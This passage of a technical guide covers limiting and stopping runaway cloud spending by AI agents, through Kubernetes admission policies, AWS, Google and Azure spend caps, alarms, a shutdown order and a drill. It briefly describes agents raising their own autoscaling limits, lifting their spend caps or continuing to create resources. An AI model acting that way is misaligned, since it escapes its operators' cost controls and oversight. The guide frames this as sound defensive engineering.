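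A coding agent may need no cloud permissions at all to change a limit. Many companies keep their settings in a repository, and a deployment program with administrator rights applies whatever reaches the main branch. If the agent can merge its own changes, it effectively has the deployment program's permissions. The shop can put the limits in a separate file and require a named person to approve changes to it. This also makes a new maximum easier to notice than it would be among 3,425 lines about fiscal years.

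The same permissions limit the damage if someone steals the agent's credentials. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for one day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of its virtual machines and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. The agency's experimental chatbot was built to use Haiku, one of the cheaper models, but the keys worked for every model. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have made each call cheaper, though the attackers could still have made as many calls as the quota allowed.

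### Rejecting a maximum above a fixed number

Kubernetes permissions apply to whole objects, so an agent that may adjust an HPA's target can also change its maxReplicas. An admission rule can allow the first change and block the second. When the agent submits a changed HPA, the Kubernetes API server checks the agent's permissions, then tests the new version against the rule. If the new version breaks the rule, the server rejects it and the old HPA stays in force.

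Kubernetes has a built-in object for such rules, the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. This one rejects any HPA with a maximum above 30:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: hpa-maximum
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["autoscaling"]
      apiVersions: ["v1", "v2"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
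      resources: ["horizontalpodautoscalers"]
  validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.maxReplicas <= 30"
    message: "maxReplicas may not exceed 30"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: hpa-maximum
spec:
  policyName: hpa-maximum
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
```

Kubernetes stores the policy but doesn't apply it without the second object, the binding. Both objects belong to the whole cluster, so an agent whose role covers only one namespace can't change them.

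The rule checks HPAs only when someone creates or edits them. An HPA that already has a maximum of 100 keeps it until the next edit, so the shop has to find and correct existing ones.

KEDA needs its own rule. If a ScaledObject omits `maxReplicaCount`, KEDA tries to create an HPA with its default maximum of 100. The API server rejects it, so the workload has no HPA, and the error goes to KEDA instead of the agent. A rule on ScaledObjects catches the mistake earlier, but it must require the field as well as limit it: `has(object.spec.maxReplicaCount) && object.spec.maxReplicaCount <= 30`. Similarly, a rule on Deployment replica counts should also cover `deployments/scale`, because the usual scaling command, `kubectl scale`, uses that subresource.

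The rule applies to each object separately, so an agent could create fifty HPAs with a maximum of 30 each, and all of them would pass. A ResourceQuota can also limit how many Deployments or HPAs a namespace contains. But a new namespace starts without a quota, so the agent shouldn't be able to create namespaces.

AWS offers a similar control for Auto Scaling groups. A permission can carry a condition on `autoscaling:MaxSize` that lets the agent edit a group only if the new maximum is 10 or less. The condition doesn't limit the number of groups either, so the shop should still withhold permission to create them.

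### A range for an agent that runs operations

An agent that handles outages at night is of little use if it can't scale anything. If the courier strike begins on a Saturday night and customers are getting errors, adding replicas is the right response, but the engineer on call may need twenty minutes to wake up and log in. The shop can let the agent change the replica count immediately within a set range and require a person to approve any change to the range.

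| Setting | The agent may choose | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas of the support agent | 10 to 30 | A maximum above 30 |
| Label-printing machines | 2 to 10 | A maximum above 10, or another group |
| Reserved concurrency for the lookup | 50 to 150 | Any other value, or deletion |
| CPU quota | Nothing | Every increase |

Each platform needs a different method to enforce the range. On Kubernetes, the shop can let the agent edit one named HPA but not create or delete any, and the admission rule keeps the maximum at 30. For the label-printing machines, the shop grants `autoscaling:SetDesiredCapacity` and withholds `autoscaling:UpdateAutoScalingGroup`, so the agent can change the number of machines only within the group's limits.

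Lambda's permission to set reserved concurrency allows any value, so the shop has to put a small program between the agent and AWS. The agent sends the program the value it wants, and the program checks that the value is between 50 and 150 before changing the setting. Only the program holds the AWS credentials. The agent must not be able to edit or deploy the program, or the check would be no safer than Khan's.

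DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to quotas. The agent measures how much of each quota is in use, forecasts when each will run out and checks whether the autoscalers' maximums fit within it. It then recommends cleaning up, adding an alarm, requesting an increase or asking a person. The only change it can make directly through AWS is to request a quota increase, which requires approval and cannot exceed a hard cap. The cap is there in case a tired reviewer approves a number with an extra zero.

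DevToCash's *Build a Terraform Cost Review Agent* (2026) describes a check that relies on fixed budget limits and uses a language model only to explain the result. A tool called Infracost estimates how much a proposed infrastructure change would add to the monthly bill, and the check compares the estimate with limits stored in a file. The model describes what causes the increase and which parts of the estimate are unreliable, but it can't apply the change. Any edit to the budget file needs a named approver, because otherwise a coding agent could raise the budget in the same proposal that adds the spending.

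This kind of cost estimate may not reflect a higher maximum. Raising maxReplicas from 30 to 1,000 starts no pods by itself, so the expected monthly bill may not change. The person approving the change needs to see the worst-case cost. For example, raising the maximum from 30 to 60 pods doubles the worst-case cost of a 60-hour fault from $3,690 to $7,380.

If the agent asks for approval every week, the range is probably too narrow, and people will start approving requests without reading them. The range should cover the busiest day the shop expects. Approval for an unusual event like the strike should have an end date, when a scheduled program outside the agent's control restores the old maximum.

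## Noticing a runaway and stopping it

With caps in place, the shop can calculate the most that a runaway could cost:

largest loss = spending rate at the cap × time until someone or something stops it.

A full Lambda pool costs the shop $120 an hour, so a 24-hour delay costs $2,880 and a 10-minute delay costs $20. Including one-cent model calls, the rate is $3,120 an hour, and the same delays cost $74,880 and $520.

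A metric may take a minute to appear, and the alarm may wait another 15 minutes to rule out a short peak. The engineer on call then needs 20 minutes to log in and 10 more to stop the work. At $120 an hour, the runaway costs $92 over those 46 minutes. If the first sign is a billing report that arrives a day late, a faster response from the engineer saves almost nothing.

### Signals by delay

The table assumes five minutes for provisioning logs and ten for early cost estimates, since the providers promise only "minutes" for both.

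| Signal | Delay | Spent by then at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Replica count, concurrency, queue length | About a minute | $2 |
| Logs of provisioning calls | Minutes | $10 |
| Early cost estimates for AI services | Minutes | $20 |
| AWS Budgets | 8 to 12 hours between updates | $960 to $1,440 |
| Full billing data | About a day, sometimes longer | $2,880 |

AWS updates its Budgets tool up to three times a day but promises new billing data only once a day in its best-practice advice, so the shop should plan for a 24-hour delay. AWS sends each alert about actual spending only once per budget period, so if someone overlooks the email on the 3rd, that alert won't repeat until the next month. Alerts based on forecasts can repeat, but they need about five weeks of usage data, so a new account for an agent starts without them.

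Provisioning logs are much faster. CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services, shows a request to start a machine within minutes. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts on three calls before giving an agent its first credential: RunInstances, which starts machines, CreateStack, which creates resources from a template, and InvokeModel. The support agent has no reason to make the first two, so even one from its identity should trigger an alert. Model calls are part of its normal work, so only an unusual number of them in a few minutes suggests a problem. These logs don't show a loop that runs entirely on machines the shop already has.

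Since December 1, 2026, AWS has shown spending on Bedrock, its service for language models, within minutes, according to *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*, a blog post by the software vendor Control Cloud. InfoQ's warning that cost data arrives too late to help therefore no longer applies to every service, though the faster data doesn't cover ordinary virtual machines or Lambda functions.

### Alarms for an autoscaler at its maximum

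A common alarm goes off when an HPA has been at its maximum number of replicas for 15 minutes. Prometheus Operator's *Kube HPA Maxed Out* explains how to respond to the alarm. Cloudera's *KubeHpaMaxedOut* gives the exact expression that triggers it and rates it as critical.

Whether 15 minutes is too long depends on the maximum number of workers. Thirty invoice workers cost $61.50 an hour including their model calls, so 15 minutes costs about $15. With a maximum of 1,000 workers, the same 15 minutes would cost over $500.

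Following the usual instructions during a runaway could make it worse. Prometheus Operator lists a too-low maximum as the first cause to check, and Conduction's *HPAMaxedOut*, a Dutch guide for on-call staff, recommends raising the maximum or optimizing the application. That is good advice during a courier strike, but the shop's own instructions should first tell staff to check whether customer messages have risen as much as the number of pods.

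The alarm also misses some runaways. An HPA with a maximum of 1,000 replicas never reaches that maximum in a namespace with a quota of 150 pods. Prometheus Operator's *Kube HPA Replicas Mismatch* describes a second alarm that covers this case. It goes off when an HPA has failed to reach its desired number of replicas for 15 minutes, for example because of a quota or a lack of nodes.

Bursts can fail to trigger either alarm. Suppose a faulty agent sends requests for eight minutes out of every twenty. The HPA reaches its maximum after about a minute and stays there for five minutes after the burst, so it spends about 12 of every 20 minutes at the maximum without setting off the alarm. The shop could add an alarm that fires when the HPA spends more than 20 minutes of any hour at its maximum.

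An alarm set at a percentage of the maximum gives earlier warning. Red Hat's *What are the metrics for MaxPods value in Horizontal Pod Autoscalers* lists the metrics needed to set one up. With a maximum of 30 workers, an alarm at 80 percent goes off at 24, just above the 22 the shop needed on its busiest day. The same percentage works for reserved concurrency on Lambda and for an Auto Scaling group's maximum size.

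### Faults that stay below the cap

An alarm on the number of pods can miss a runaway when traffic is low. Suppose one customer request arrives every five minutes on a quiet night, and a faulty prompt has raised the number of invoice searches per request from 2.5 to 10. At two minutes per search, only four searches run at once. Ten run at once on a normal day, so the alarm won't go off.

The number of searches per ticket has quadrupled, though, and an alarm on that ratio would catch the fault at any hour. It also wouldn't go off during the strike, when tickets and searches rise together. The shop might set the threshold at five searches per ticket, averaged over an hour. The shop also needs a separate alarm for searches that don't belong to any open ticket, because two agents that keep replying to each other may not create a ticket.

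According to Control Cloud, AWS now estimates the cost of each agent and session on Bedrock AgentCore almost immediately, and customers can set alarms on those estimates. The costs are estimated because the model provider bills for tokens by account, and the bill doesn't show which agent used them.

*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) instead describes alerts that compare early signs of a service's daily cost in one project with a seasonal baseline. Each alert lists the three billing items that contributed most to the rise. These alerts can detect a fault well below any cap, but only if the fault is large compared with normal spending. Hung requests that cost $10.80 an hour add $259 a day, which would stand out in a project that normally spends $50 a day but probably not in one that spends $5,000.

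### Google's spend caps

Many large companies built their own spend caps before Google offered them, according to *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* (McMullin and Gupta, 2026). Some of these caps stopped spending by removing the payment method from the account. Google announced its version as a private preview in April 2026 and opened a wider preview on July 27, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. The April list of services included Google Maps, but the current list does not.

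Each spend cap applies to one service in one project for one calendar month. Caps are available for only four services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. They don't cover GKE or Compute Engine, which provides Google Cloud's virtual machines, so they can't limit the shop's nodes.

If the invoice workers run on GKE and call the Gemini API, a cap on the API stops most of the spending. Thirty workers then cost $1.50 an hour instead of $61.50. But their searches fail and the messages return to the queue, so the HPA keeps all thirty running until someone intervenes.

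Google Cloud compares the cap with estimated costs at list prices, before discounts and credits. A customer with a 20 percent discount would reach a $2,000 cap when its actual cost is $1,600. Google sends emails at 50, 80 and 100 percent of the cap. Once the cap is reached, it blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish.

Caps don't stop spending immediately. Nambi says that caps on AI services trigger within minutes, and Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, warns that they are not "hard caps". In its example, a project with a $10 cap spends $11 before the service stops. The excess depends on the spending rate, not the size of the cap. If an agent makes $3,000 worth of model calls an hour, it will overspend by $500 during a ten-minute delay. Google has no fast estimate for some services, which it doesn't name, and uses ordinary billing data for them instead.

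Nambi says the block stays until someone lifts it, but Google Cloud's documentation says it ends automatically at the start of the next month. An unfixed loop that reaches a $2,000 cap on January 31 can therefore spend another $2,000 from February 1. A monthly cap also allows the most runaway spending at the start of the month. If the shop normally spends $1,500 a month, a fault on the 1st can use nearly the whole $2,000, while one on the 28th can use only about $650.

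Lifting a cap by hand is risky because the service then runs without one for the rest of the month unless someone sets a higher amount. Google doesn't allow changes to the amount while the block is in force, so the shop has to lift the cap first and raise it afterwards. Everything the project has already spent that month counts toward the new cap. In Firebase's example, raising the cap from $10 to $20 after spending $11 leaves $9 to spend.

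An agent with the Owner role on its project could lift its own spend cap. The shop should withhold that role and the permission `billing.resourcebudgets.configureSpendCap`. It should also prevent the agent from moving the project to another billing account, because the move deletes the project's caps and ends any block.

### Spending limits on AWS and Azure

AWS and Microsoft introduced several new spending controls between September and December 2026. The table compares them with Google's caps and two older tools.

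| Control | Availability in December 2026 | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google spend cap | Preview | New requests to one of four services | Virtual machines and GKE |
| AWS budget action | All customers | New launches, and chosen machines or databases | Relies on late billing data |
| AWS project spend limit | Limited release | All resources in a project | Few customers have it |
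| AWS AI budget | Since December 1 | Bedrock model calls in an account | Everything outside Bedrock |
| Microsoft Foundry cost control | Preview | Requests to models and agents in Foundry | Ordinary Azure machines |
| Azure spending limit | Subscriptions with credit | The whole subscription | Pay-as-you-go customers |

A budget action runs when spending passes a threshold, either automatically or after a person approves it. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, it can apply a policy that denies new launches, or it can stop specific virtual machines and databases. The policy doesn't stop machines that are already running. A company's central account can apply a policy to the agent's account but can't stop machines there, so the company has to set up the stop action in the agent's own account.

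Stopping machines this way doesn't work in an Auto Scaling group, because the group restarts or replaces them. AWS says the shop needs a second action that removes permissions from the role the group uses to launch machines.

The project spend limit is much broader, because AWS pauses the whole project and stops all its resources when the month's usage reaches the limit. Three optional controls act earlier, based on when AWS expects the project to reach the limit. About seven days before that date, AWS blocks new resources, including machines that an autoscaler tries to add. It pauses idle resources at five days and the most expensive active resources at four. These controls suit slow growth. If $500 of the limit remains, a fault that spends $120 an hour will use it up in about four hours.

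Some of these pauses are hard to undo. To pause an expensive virtual machine, AWS saves copies of its disks and then terminates the machine. For a Lambda function, it disables the triggers and removes provisioned concurrency, which is easy to reverse. For a customized model with reserved capacity on Bedrock, it deletes the model's weights. If nobody acts within 90 days after AWS pauses the whole project, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

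The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of likely spending, whichever is higher. A costly month raises the next month's minimum, so a fault that cost the shop $3,000 in November could prevent it from setting a $200 limit in December.

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, dates the announcement of this limit to September 16 and argues that such caps should be on by default. The main objection is that businesses don't want a budget cap to stop their applications from working. Willison expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That seems right for an agent's test project. But a shop's checkout may earn more in a busy hour than a fault would cost, so it belongs in a project without such a limit.

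AWS's new AI budgets can run by the day, week or month, and they start blocking Bedrock calls within minutes of spending reaching the limit, according to Control Cloud. Only account-level budgets block calls, while budgets for a user or group just send notices. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, describes a separate feature, Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators set dollar limits for users and groups and block spending once it reaches them.

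Microsoft's preview is more detailed. Foundry, its platform for building agents, can give each project, agent or session its own budget in dollars or tokens, according to Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026). Once the budget runs out, Foundry rejects new requests with error 429, hours before the cost appears in Azure's billing reports. A budget for each session comes close to an allowance for each ticket, and a daily reset avoids the problem that a monthly cap barely limits spending early in the month. But 200 agents with $50 a day each can spend $10,000 a day. Microsoft doesn't recommend the preview for production.

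Azure's older spending limit shuts down virtual machines when a subscription's credit runs out. According to Microsoft's *Change the Azure spending limit*, the limit isn't available for pay-as-you-go subscriptions.

### Stopping the work in the right order

Deployments and autoscalers replace whatever a person removes, so the shop should start with the source of the work and leave the machines until last:

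1. Stop whatever creates new jobs. The shop can turn off the invoice-search tool in the program that runs the agent's tools, so that customers can still ask about parcels. If the agent has its own cloud credentials, the shop should also deny them all permissions. Otherwise the agent may keep creating resources, as in the DN42 incident.
2. Set the function's reserved concurrency to zero, or lower the maximum number of workers. This blocks new runs from every trigger. Requests in progress can continue for up to 15 minutes on Lambda, which adds at most $30 at $120 an hour.
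3. Disable the triggers, so that throttled messages don't end up in the dead-letter queue.
4. Clear the backlog. The shop copies real customers' messages to another queue, saves a few of the loop's messages for the investigation, and deletes the rest.
5. Remove the machines by lowering the group's minimum and desired capacity as well as its maximum.

For an invoice search that runs on Lambda, with other workers in an Auto Scaling group, steps 2 to 5 might look like this:

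```bash
# 2. Block new runs
aws lambda put-function-concurrency \
  --function-name invoice-search \
  --reserved-concurrent-executions 0

# 3. Stop reading from the queue
aws lambda update-event-source-mapping \
  --uuid "$INVOICE_QUEUE_TRIGGER" --no-enabled

# 4. Delete all messages, after copying the real ones
aws sqs purge-queue --queue-url "$INVOICE_QUEUE_URL"

# 5. Remove the machines
aws autoscaling update-auto-scaling-group \
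  --auto-scaling-group-name agent-workers \
  --min-size 0 --max-size 0 --desired-capacity 0
```

On Kubernetes, an HPA's maximum can't be zero, but an operator can set the Deployment to zero replicas, which pauses an ordinary HPA. KEDA may start the workers again while messages are waiting, so a workload that uses KEDA also needs the annotation `autoscaling.keda.sh/paused-replicas: "0"` on its ScaledObject.

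Doing the steps in the wrong order can restart the growth:

| Mistake | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Stopping machines in an Auto Scaling group first | The group starts replacements |
| Deleting Kubernetes nodes first | The pods wait for space, and the autoscaler adds nodes |
| Lowering the maximum but leaving the source running | The queue grows, and the workers return when someone restores the maximum |
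| Enabling the triggers before clearing the queue | The loop's old messages start new searches |
| Deleting the reserved concurrency instead of setting it to zero | The function can use the shared pool again |
| Lifting a spend cap before fixing the loop | The loop continues without a cap |

The shop should then look in every region for idle resources that still cost money, such as disks, load balancers and provisioned concurrency. To confirm that the runaway has stopped, it should check replica counts and concurrency rather than the bill, which will keep rising for about a day as earlier charges arrive. When the shop restarts the searches, it can begin with one worker and watch the number of searches per ticket before restoring the old maximum.

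A program could carry out the first three steps as soon as an alarm goes off. At $3,120 an hour, a runaway stopped after five minutes costs $260, compared with $2,392 after 46 minutes. But a false alarm could stop legitimate work. Invoice searches can wait, so an automatic stop makes sense for them. A person should decide whether to stop the agent that talks to customers, and its cap has to be low enough that the shop can afford what the agent spends while that person decides.

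### A drill

Conduction suggests testing the alarm outside production, with a deliberately low maximum and artificial load. The shop can also test the caps and the stopping procedure by running a small loop, which costs about a dollar.

The drill needs a separate cloud account with no customer data and no access to other accounts. The account should have copies of the shop's alarms and of the admission rule that rejects HPAs with a maximum above 30. A worker on Kubernetes takes a message from a queue, waits ten seconds and puts two messages back. It calls no language model. An HPA runs one worker for every five messages, up to five workers. Every message carries an end time one hour after the drill starts, and workers discard messages after that, so the loop ends even if the attempt to stop it fails. The loop doesn't run on Lambda because Lambda's loop detection might end it too early.

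The test starts with 30 messages, so the HPA calculates that six workers are needed but stops at the maximum of five. Together, the five workers remove 30 messages a minute and add 60, so the queue holds about 480 after 15 minutes, when the alarm should go off. Meanwhile, someone uses a copy of the agent's role to try to raise the maximum to 50. An engineer who didn't write the stopping procedure then follows it.

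| Value to record | Expected result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of workers | 5 | 6 or more |
| Attempt to raise the maximum to 50 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Time from the first message to the alert | Under 20 minutes | Later, or the alert reaches nobody who can act |
| Time from the alert to the last loop message processed | Under 30 minutes | Longer, or only the end time stops the loop |
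| Workers and machines 30 minutes after the stop | None left from the drill | Any still running |
| Queue length after the triggers are back on | Zero | It grows again |
| Charges two days later | About a dollar | Charges the shop can't explain |

A spend cap needs its own test. The shop can set a $10 cap on the Gemini API in a test project and run a script that spends $60 an hour. At that rate, each dollar spent above the cap represents a one-minute delay in stopping the spending. The same test of a project spend limit on AWS costs at least $20, the lowest limit AWS allows.

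The measured times replace the guesses in the loss formula. If the alert and the stop together take 70 minutes instead of the planned 46, a full Lambda pool can cost $140 instead of $92, or, with model calls included, $3,640 instead of $2,392. If the shop can't afford that loss, it has to lower the cap or make the stop automatic.
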